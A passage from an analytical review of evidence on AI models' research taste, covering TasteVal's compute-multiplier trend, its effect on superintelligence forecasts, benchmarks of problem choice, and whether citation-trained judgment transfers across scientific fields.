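The compute multiplier doubled about every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). A single growth rate fits it poorly. But the final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in pace.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows down as the score rises. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.05 to the score, for experts and models alike. These invented numbers show how two models with better taste would compare with the expert:

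| Hours used | Expert | Model with multiplier 2 | Model with multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The better model reaches the expert's final score in 10 hours and the other model takes 20, but the better model's own final score is less than 5% higher. The real results have the same pattern. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the multiplier grew about eightfold, while the final score rose by about 60%.

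The multiplier is the natural measure for a company with more ideas than computing power, because it shows how much more the company can do with the same chips. The final score is more relevant to someone who wants to know how much better the finished product will be.

The flattening could also explain the break in December 2025. If models' scores rise steadily but experts need more computing time for each further gain than for the last, the time a model saves will grow faster and faster without the models improving any faster. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the break remained after many changes to their method, such as comparing every model directly with the experts or leaving out the two newest models. These checks make it unlikely that their method produced the break, but they do not rule out the flattening as its cause.

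### Unclear goals, noise and new ideas

Karpathy's agent, which improved the training of a small language model overnight, had an objective score to work with, and so does the Researcher in TasteVal. To find out how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model knew its work would be scored but not how, and could not see any official scores while it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

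With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had done the normal version. Both models responded sensibly by building their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden data, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, which often predicted the final score poorly. Devising a good measure when nobody provides one is part of research taste, and the newer model seems better at it.

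If the true effect is a halving, it is small compared with the trend, since one doubling would offset it and takes about three months at the recent rate. The two models also lost similar proportions, so there is no sign yet that progress is slower when the goal is less clear. But hiding the score is a mild version of the difficulty Karpathy had in mind. The Researcher still knew that its work would be scored numerically, and the task description gave it a good idea of what would score well.

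Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured the variation between runs, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run. Experts typically changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway. Jaffe and Sherburn based these observations on the transcripts they reviewed, not on a count of how often each behavior occurred.

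Fable 5.1 did well despite these habits, perhaps because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little scoring noise, where trusting a single result is less risky. A high multiplier on TasteVal is therefore weaker evidence about fields with noisier experiments.

Another limit concerns originality. An AI labelled 540 of the models' final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, according to how far they departed from published methods:

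- Tuned submissions followed an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combined published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contained at least one component that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments, including failures, from the most successful tenth of attempts, and found that none of those was invented either. Composed submissions were the most common kind among attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5, and modified ones were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

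The experts do not appear to have been more original. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. This is probably because the tasks reward skilful combination of existing methods, or because 40 hours on one chip is too little to invent something better. Either way, TasteVal provides no evidence about what a model would do once existing methods stopped producing improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further progress needs new ideas.

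A separate experiment suggests that models are slowly improving at one part of research taste, predicting results. Researchers who can predict a result do not need to use computing time to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the results that came before each one, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They measured errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Always guessing the previous score would give an error of 0.608, and chance variation makes an error of at least 0.211 unavoidable. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

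That pace is hard to reconcile with a multiplier that doubles every three months, unless most of the recent gains come from something other than better prediction. Greater persistence may explain some of them. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved the chosen solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often spent the remaining time adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

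### What the trend would do to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Model's estimate of how quickly taste improves, which came from its forecasters, with their own measurement. They measured general capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on this index, compared with every 15.7 points before. They kept Kokotajlo's other parameters from August 2026 and ran 10,000 simulations.

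| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity (better taste alone makes progress accelerate) | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn fairly call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval around 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. For the extrapolations to be right, the trend would also have to continue for years and hold for experiments far larger than one H100 can run.

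The calculation also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, most importantly problem choice, improve at the same rate as experimental taste. Suppose, as a rough example, that overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and problem choice. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points but problem choice doubles only every 15.7, as experimental taste did before the break, overall taste doubles about every 7.1 points. That is close to Kokotajlo's figure, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear. If problem choice did not improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, and superintelligence would arrive later than in his original forecast.

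There is some reason to doubt that problem choice keeps up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals was better only 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. However, this result measures a gap in ability at one point in time, and the forecast depends on the rate of improvement.

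Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself. For that to happen in the model, each extra ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated an increase of about 9%, not counting better taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn include taste, they find that progress would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But this requires AI to direct every experiment and no research money to go to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

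METR has since provided more direct evidence on the speed of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, although Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. These findings make a fast feedback loop more plausible, but they don't show how much of the speedup comes from taste, since AI also saves researchers time by writing code and doing many other tasks.

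Results from new models will soon show whether TasteVal's trend continues. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the best model released three months after Opus 5.5 should score about 4.6. A score well below the trend would suggest that the easier gains from tuning and combining known methods had run out. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after the models in TasteVal, is one candidate for this test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the company's first externally deployed model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

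### How much the result shows about other fields

Models equalled or outperformed the experts on these tasks without having the experts' experience in the field. Like the success of Karpathy's agent, this suggests that experience working in a specialty is not always necessary. It does not show that the models' judgment extends to other fields, because all the tasks were in AI research.

AI research may also be unusually easy to learn from text. Its researchers publish many of their methods and much of their code, and the Researcher could search the web throughout the task. A model can also get practice without having had a research career, because an AI company can have it run thousands of machine learning experiments during training and reward it for good results. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, but they cannot be sure. So Opus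 5.5 could have succeeded through judgment that would work in any field, or through a great deal of reading and practice in AI research. In the second case, the same training method might still work in other fields, which is claim (b), but training a model for virology would require examples from virology.

Performance is uneven even within AI work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how its staff use AI agents, estimates that agents working alone succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. These tasks depend on coding as well as taste, so the differences do not measure taste alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest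 ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Designing good experiments for a well-defined problem is evidently not enough to do a whole job, even at an organization that studies AI.

The same design could directly test models in another field, such as virology. A model would describe experiments, technicians would carry them out without adding advice, and experienced virologists would set the baseline. The obstacle is time, because Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each attempt at a TasteVal task. At two weeks per experiment, a single attempt would take about 48 weeks.

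## Tests of problem choice in AI research

A version of TasteVal that tested problem choice would take much longer than 48 weeks, even in AI research. An attempt at a TasteVal task can be scored because somebody else chose the task and decided how to score it. To score the choice of problem, a funder would have to pay equally skilled teams to pursue every candidate direction, including the unpromising ones, and wait years to see what each produced. Experts might still disagree about which results were worth having.

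Problem choice is hard to test directly because a direction that researchers reject leaves no result, and one that fails may have been a poor choice or just badly carried out. Tests of AI models therefore use indirect measures, such as what scientists worked on later, what a project's researchers wanted to do next, or which proposals experts prefer.

### Predicting what a field will do next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six AI models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and compared the research proposals the models wrote with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, mostly in groups of 300. For some groups, they received only a description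 of the area. For others, they also received assigned topics, a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, or access to earlier proposals.

The comparison covers citations and ideas. Citation matching measures how much a proposal and a paper build on the same literature, by dividing the number of sources they share by the total number of different sources they cite. If each cites 20 sources and ten are the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 33%. For idea matching, another AI model compares summaries of the two documents, including their problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer agreements count for more.

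Zhong and colleagues set a human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The models averaged about 26% of this level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group reached half of it on either measure.

Models did better at finding a field's general directions. In the field of automated research, the most successful groups covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers worked on, though they combined these differently than the researchers did. The gap between models and humans grew as the comparison became more specific. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote on assigned topics in this field, it matched the problem of 3.4% of the human papers, against a human level of 19%, and the research plan of 0.1%, against 3%. These rates are about 18% and 3% of the human levels.

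However, a different approach is not necessarily worse. One 2026 paper studied how a trained world model could adapt to a changing environment without losing what it had learned. Its method added a small set of adjustable values to the model and updated them as the model ran. A proposal from DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the same problem left the model unchanged and gave it a store of past observations to consult. This counts as a failure to match, although nobody has shown that it would work less well.

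Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that matched no human paper were overlooked opportunities. They asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half papers from 2026, without saying which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Unmatched proposals scored 47 and matched ones 54. This is some evidence that most of the ideas nobody pursued were weaker. But the reviewers correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, which may have affected their ratings. Human researchers also drop many of their bad ideas before publishing, and the proposals had not been filtered this way.

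A more serious problem with using matching to measure taste is that the qualities that make a proposal resemble later papers are evidently not the same as those that make it good. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched roughly three times as many human ideas as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall ratings (23, against 47 for DeepSeek's and 49 for the human papers).

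The comparison with the human level also favors the human authors. Writing in 2026, they could read other papers from that year and talk to the people behind them, while the models had to work from literature that ended in 2025. A fairer baseline would come from researchers who wrote proposals in December 2025. None of the six models was among those that did best on TasteVal, so the 18% is weak evidence about the strongest models.

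Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, used a similar method but gave more credit for matching important papers. Two AI systems produced 100 ideas each from literature published before June 2023. One could search that literature, while the other received only the name of a topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months and gave each idea the score of the best paper it matched:

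score = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citation scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most cited paper in the collection, and the venue score is 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea that matches nothing scores 0. The system with search averaged 0.297 and the other 0.119. An AI judge that read the ideas without information about later papers scored the systems almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

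The score mostly reflects where the matching papers appeared. The median for the system with search was 0.403, almost exactly what an idea gets for matching a leading-conference paper that has very few citations compared with the most cited one. The average idea from this system matched nine papers, so matching at least one from a leading conference was not very hard.

Both systems also used a model whose training data run to December 2023. Jiang calls the six months after June a safety margin, but data from those months may include some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

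Among the ideas from the system with search, those the AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to resemble important later papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. This may be true, but the method would produce a negative correlation even if the judge's novelty ratings were accurate, because new ideas resemble fewer papers.

*Proof of Time* (2026) asks models for predictions instead of ideas. A model receives evidence from before a certain date, without internet access, and predicts things that become known later, such as which papers win awards or how a researcher's interests change. *Proof of Time* calls the benchmark semi-verifiable because anyone can check whether a paper won an award but not whether it deserved to. The benchmark tests foresight more than problem choice, since a good forecaster could correctly predict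 that a field will spend two years on something unimportant.

### Choosing the next step in a project

A researcher mid-project usually chooses between a few directions suggested by the results so far. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the goal and main results of a real project and asked which of two directions the project should pursue next. One direction came from the future work suggested in the project's own paper, and the other came from a similar paper. The test used 80 such pairs, based on 19 machine learning papers.

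Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in each order, and counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times. Random answers would agree in 25% of pairs. The models agreed in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%.

In a small pilot, ten people judged 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so random answers would have scored 50%, and their score is not directly comparable with the models' scores. A model whose answer changes with the order picks the authors' direction in one of the two orders, so the models' scores can be roughly converted by counting half of these cases as correct. This puts every model between 54% and 76%. The human score falls within that range, so the pilot gives no reason to think the models were worse than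 people at this task.

This is a questionable test of judgment, though, because in 64 of the 80 pairs the authors' direction was more similar to the project description in wording and subject. A program that always picked the more similar text would score 80%, better than every model.

The models' disagreements with authors were sometimes sensible. One project had built a scientific assistant from several AI agents, and it sent tasks to the right agent 90% of the time. The authors wanted to improve how the system coordinated its agents and connected to scientific computing. Opus 4.5 preferred to make the agents more dependable over long tasks, because at 90% accuracy a sequence of ten steps would succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Trehan and Chopra accept that such a choice could be better than the authors', so they report agreement rather than accuracy. They also found that models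 often disagreed with authors in the same way. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the direction the authors had not chosen.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher, judged in hindsight. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, an April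 2026 model, 64% of the time.

Anthropic notes that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so the comparison is not like-for-like. Suppose a researcher and a model each make a bad choice in 100 of 1,000 decisions, independently of each other. In the 100 cases where the researcher chose badly, the model would choose well about 90 times. It would therefore beat the researcher in about 90% of the selected cases, even though the two are equally good overall. The 64% figure therefore cannot show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

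The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The judge is itself a Claude model and may favour the way other Claude models reason. Finding out why a training run crashes is closer to experimental taste than to problem choice, because the researcher has already decided what to investigate. Anthropic says in the same document that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

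### Agreement with experts and with citations

TASTE, Baig and colleagues' test of AI safety proposals, uses expert preference as its standard. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals, all written by Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals predicted another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

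Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 unusually clear pairs, and both Fable 5's 60% agreement and the other researchers' estimated 77% apply to those pairs. On a typical pair, there may be little expert agreement for a model to match.

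Fable 5 appears to have erred more often when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall figure of 60% comes from the same setup, it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, compared with the nine expected from guessing. This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, though both they and the researchers were told not to focus on this. Companies may be able to correct a bias this specific without improving the model's judgment in general.

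Opus 5.0 roughly equalled the best experts at designing experiments in TasteVal, but in TASTE its preferences between proposals matched those of AI safety researchers about as often as chance would predict. This suggests that current models, at least, can be good at designing experiments without being good at choosing problems. The evidence is limited, because each model's TASTE result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored experiments by what they achieved, whereas TASTE scores agreement with researchers' opinions, and a model could be poor at predicting those opinions and still choose good problems.

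Conference reviews provide many more expert opinions. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, AI judges rated unsound ideas as sound. This tests only part of problem choice, because a sound proposal may still not be worth pursuing.

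*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that individual scientists' ratings of an unchanged idea drifted between evaluations, although the weight they gave each criterion stayed about the same.

TastyBench, from December 2025, used citations instead of experts to rank 38 papers from early 2024, based on how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. All the papers proposed ways to improve AI reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. AI models read a summary of each paper's idea, without its results, and compared the papers in pairs. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, with a correlation of 0.525, but those sections often contain hints of the results.

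No human researchers attempted the task, so it may be nearly impossible for anyone to do from a short summary. The 38 papers were also hard to tell apart because each had at least 20 citations, which excluded real failures. Trehan and Chopra object to citations as a standard because citation counts partly reflect the authors' fame and the venue's prestige. But citations exist in nearly every field, so they are convenient for training and testing models across fields.

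### Running every proposal

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) addressed the lack of results for rejected ideas by testing every idea the models proposed. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed and ranked five small experiments to test whether a new direction deserved a larger study. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Other AI agents attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, with a limit of 45 minutes on one chip. Three AI auditors then judged the results.

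The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but it is unclear whether the models could tell which were best. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The model's ranking beat this rule by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

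Most proposals were also fairly predictable. About two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, alone and as teams.

AI reviewers judged that 42 of GPT-6 Astra's 70 experiments went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of, compared with only 10 of Opus 5.5's 65. Since Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier in TasteVal, this is another sign that skill at designing experiments for a given problem does not guarantee originality in choosing what to study. The more original experiments were not necessarily more promising, however, as the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the experiments of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 than for those of Astra and a related OpenAI model.

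AI models made all the value judgments in Kanke's study, and two of them were also among the six models being tested. No human researchers proposed or ranked experiments for comparison. The auditors knew how each experiment had turned out and tended to prefer those with clear results. A 45-minute experiment also cannot show whether a direction will still look worthwhile after two years of work. Even so, this method comes closest to a real test of choice, because it shows what the model gave up by ranking one experiment above another.

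### What each standard rewards

These standards can give opposite verdicts on the same idea.

| Standard | What scores well | What can score badly despite being good |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to later papers | Ideas that many researchers were about to pursue | An idea that nobody pursued |
| The authors' own plans | The natural continuation of a project | A better direction that the authors missed |
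| Hindsight about a session | Steps that would have worked | A sensible step that happened to fail |
| Expert preference | Ideas that fit the experts' habits | An idea from outside their way of thinking |
| Citations | Fashionable or widely useful work | Important work in a neglected area |
| AI audits of completed experiments | Experiments with clear results | A worthwhile question with an unclear first result |

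Chris Olah bet on understanding neural networks when that was an unpopular choice. If evaluators had compared his idea with other people's papers from the next eight months, they would probably have counted it as a miss. A panel of typical experts might well have preferred something else, and auditors could have found little of value in his early attempts, many of which did not work well. An AI that chose problems as Olah did might therefore do badly on all three tests for years.

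That possibility limits how an AI company could use these standards for training. A model trained to match later papers would get better at predicting the field, which might help a company produce the same results a few months sooner. But the training wouldn't reward it for proposing ideas the field was overlooking. The possibility is still no reason to assume that low-scoring models choose problems well, since most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reasons.

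### Established and emerging areas

If a model has to learn problem choice from each area's history, it should do worse in new areas, which have less history. Zhong and colleagues tested models in two established areas, machine learning systems and code generation, and two emerging ones, world models and automated research. The table shows how close the models came to the human level in each area. The last column covers only the groups that could read one another's earlier proposals.

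| Area | Human papers from 2026 | Citation matching, share of human level | Idea matching, share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 5,188 | 20% | 18% |
| Code generation | 3,375 | 21% | 16% |
| World models | 1,867 | 28% | 19% |
| Automated research | 1,136 | 35% | 24% |

The models came closest in automated research, the newest area. Exposure to the 2026 papers during training probably doesn't explain this, because the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the other four.

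But the newest area is also the smallest, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to its researchers having fewer directions to choose from. The way they measured matching may add to it. They set the human level by comparing each paper with its closest match among the other papers in its area, and there were 5,187 of these in machine learning systems but only 1,135 in automated research. The models had 300 proposals in each area, so the human papers had a bigger advantage in machine learning systems. This probably explains only part of the pattern, since matching rose slowly when some models had many more proposals.

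The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that models need a long record in each area, and almost no evidence about more distant fields. A model that knows code generation already knows most of the methods used in automated research, so moving between the two is more like a small pivot than a change of field. Even moves of this size may be difficult for human experts. Baig and colleagues found that their researchers sometimes had to judge proposals from parts of AI safety they did not know well, and recommended that future studies match proposals to each researcher's narrower specialty.

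## Tests of whether AI judgment carries over to other fields

IdeaTaste covers only areas of AI. A more direct test of transfer is to train a model's judgment in one field and measure it in others. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for one part of taste, the ability to predict which research will have the most influence.

### How citations can train judgment

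Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. This is closer to problem choice than to experimental taste. Their method has three steps:

1. They built pairs of papers. Starting with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, they matched papers from the same narrow subject area and about the same time. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This left about 720,000 pairs.
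2. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper. It reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and chooses. It makes eight attempts at each pair, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the attempts that beat the average of the eight more likely. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair.
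3. They trained another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight possible follow-ups. Scientific Judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. An idea that beats five of the seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

The method needs no hand ratings, and nearly every field has citations, so it is a natural candidate for claim (b), that one way of learning judgment works in every field. Tong and colleagues also tested something closer to claim (a), that the same judgment works in every field, by training some versions of Scientific Judge only on computer science.

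### From computer science to physics and biology

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and got credit only if it chose the more cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model.

| Field of the test papers | No citation training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
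|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields, such as economics and statistics | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

The useful figure for claim (a) is the share of a specialist model's improvement that a model without training in the field also achieves. In physics, training on computer science alone produced about 39% of the improvement that came from training on all fields, which included nearly 600,000 pairs of physics papers. The share was about 35% in mathematics and 53% in the other fields. The mathematics figure is especially uncertain because only about 200 of the test pairs came from mathematics.

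Judgment carried over far more in an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its computer science version scored 79.1% in physics and its all-field version scored 79.4%, so the physics papers added almost nothing. In mathematics, the computer science version did slightly better than the all-field one. It is unclear why the two models differ so much, so the share of this judgment that transfers could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all.

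Part of the improvement over untrained models does not reflect better taste. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5% before training, far worse than random guessing, probably because it tended to choose the same position regardless of which paper was there. Training on papers from any field can correct this. The comparison between two trained versions is better evidence because this problem affects it less.

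Transfer looks weaker in biology. Tong and colleagues tested the all-field versions on 160 pairs from bioRxiv, a similar website for biologists. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, a difference of only nine pairs. These pairs should if anything have been easier than those in the main test, because the more cited paper had at least four times as many citations as the other, rather than at least twice as many. Tong and colleagues say the training data contained no biology, although their "other fields" included some quantitative biology. This small test is their closest result to a laboratory science such as virology.

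### Good research or cited research

Scientific Judge might have learned only that famous authors, leading universities and fashionable topics attract citations. To check this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs of papers in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same narrow area and the same three months. In another 245 pairs, the two papers had titles and abstracts that were very similar in meaning. Citation training still raised the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points across these tests. It also improved their accuracy on papers that appeared after the base models' release, so the gains did not come only from memorized citation counts.

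These checks rule out the simplest explanations, but a paper can still attract citations in many ways without being better research. A method that thousands of people can use will usually collect more citations than a careful answer to a narrow question. In one example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge rates a paper on an optimization method higher partly because such methods stay useful for longer than ways of generating training data. It is probably right about the citations, but its task did not include judging whether the optimization paper was the better use of its authors' time.

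Tong and colleagues also tested Scientific Judge on peer reviewers' scores, which it had not seen in training. For papers submitted to ICLR, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% after training, which suggests that the model learned something that experts value too. But the test used only papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. The two papers in a typical pair were about six points apart on a ten-point scale, so the clarity of the writing alone might be enough to tell many of them apart.

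The abstracts are a bigger difficulty for problem choice, because authors write them after they know how the project turned out and usually mention the main result. An abstract often shows that an experiment succeeded, which a researcher choosing a problem can't know yet. Scientific Judge could therefore be excellent at recognizing finished work that will be influential and still be poor at deciding what to work on.

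Scientific Thinker does have to propose work before anyone has done it. A panel of three language models preferred the larger version's ideas to those it produced before training 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary model in place of Scientific Judge, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at winning comparisons, and the citation data added 8.5 points. The panel was asked which idea would get more citations, the same question that had decided the rewards during training. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact.

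The results for Scientific Judge are the best evidence so far for a limited form of (a). Some of what makes papers influential is the same in computer science and physics, and a model can learn it in one field and use it in the other.

### Predicting journals in the social sciences

A different measure of quality gives a much less favourable result. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for much the same reasons as Trehan and Chopra, and because citations take years to accumulate. They trained models to predict which of four journal tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published a paper. The models read only a short pitch with the research question and theory, without the methods or results, which makes this a better test of judging an idea in advance.

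They trained separate models for eight fields, on about 2,100 to 5,600 examples each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, while two leading general models averaged about 32%. In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% on pitches where the vote was not tied.

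Gong and colleagues then tested the models trained on management in the other seven fields. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, averaged 32.4%, no better than a general model without that training. The same model averaged 58.1% when trained on examples from each field. Management training therefore gave it only about a fifth of the improvement over guessing that training in the right field did. GPT-4.1, the largest model they trained, transferred best, at 37.9%.

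This strongly supports (b), since one cheap method worked in all eight fields, and it counts against (a). Management and public administration are surely closer to each other than computer science is to physics, yet much less judgment carried over between them. One likely reason is that broad methods and active topics attract citations everywhere, while each field has its own idea of what belongs in its best journals. The number of training examples may also matter, because a model trained on few examples may learn more of their peculiarities. The computer science versions of Scientific Judge learned from about 75,000 pairs, compared with 4,479 examples in management.

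The high scores within each field could also come from training that teaches models to recognize a journal's usual topics, not to judge the quality of a pitch. This could happen if the top psychology journals publish more work on some topics than others. Gong and colleagues reply that if such surface cues were enough, models without this training would do better than chance. But an untrained model may not know which topics go with which journals, and a few thousand examples could teach it this. Testing the models on journals they never saw in training would be a good check.

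Gong and colleagues see their results as a way to recover what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Individual reviewers agree very little and cannot fully explain their standards, but thousands of their decisions form a pattern. If this is right, an AI might be able to learn some of a field's taste without joining its conversations, which Collins and Thorne suppose is necessary. Consistent with this, a model that Gong and colleagues trained to reason its way to an answer scored only 40.3% in management, well below the models that learned directly from examples.

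The record also goes out of date, as Sourbut's account of taste would predict. A model that learned from management papers published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7% on papers from the second half of 2025 or later, compared with 58.3% when the same model learned from recent papers. Its advantage over guessing was about two thirds as large with the older papers. There were also fewer of them to learn from, so age may not explain the whole drop. The model trained on older papers rated far too many papers "exceptional", and Gong and colleagues think this happened because journals have become more selective.

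### AI proposals against a leading political scientist

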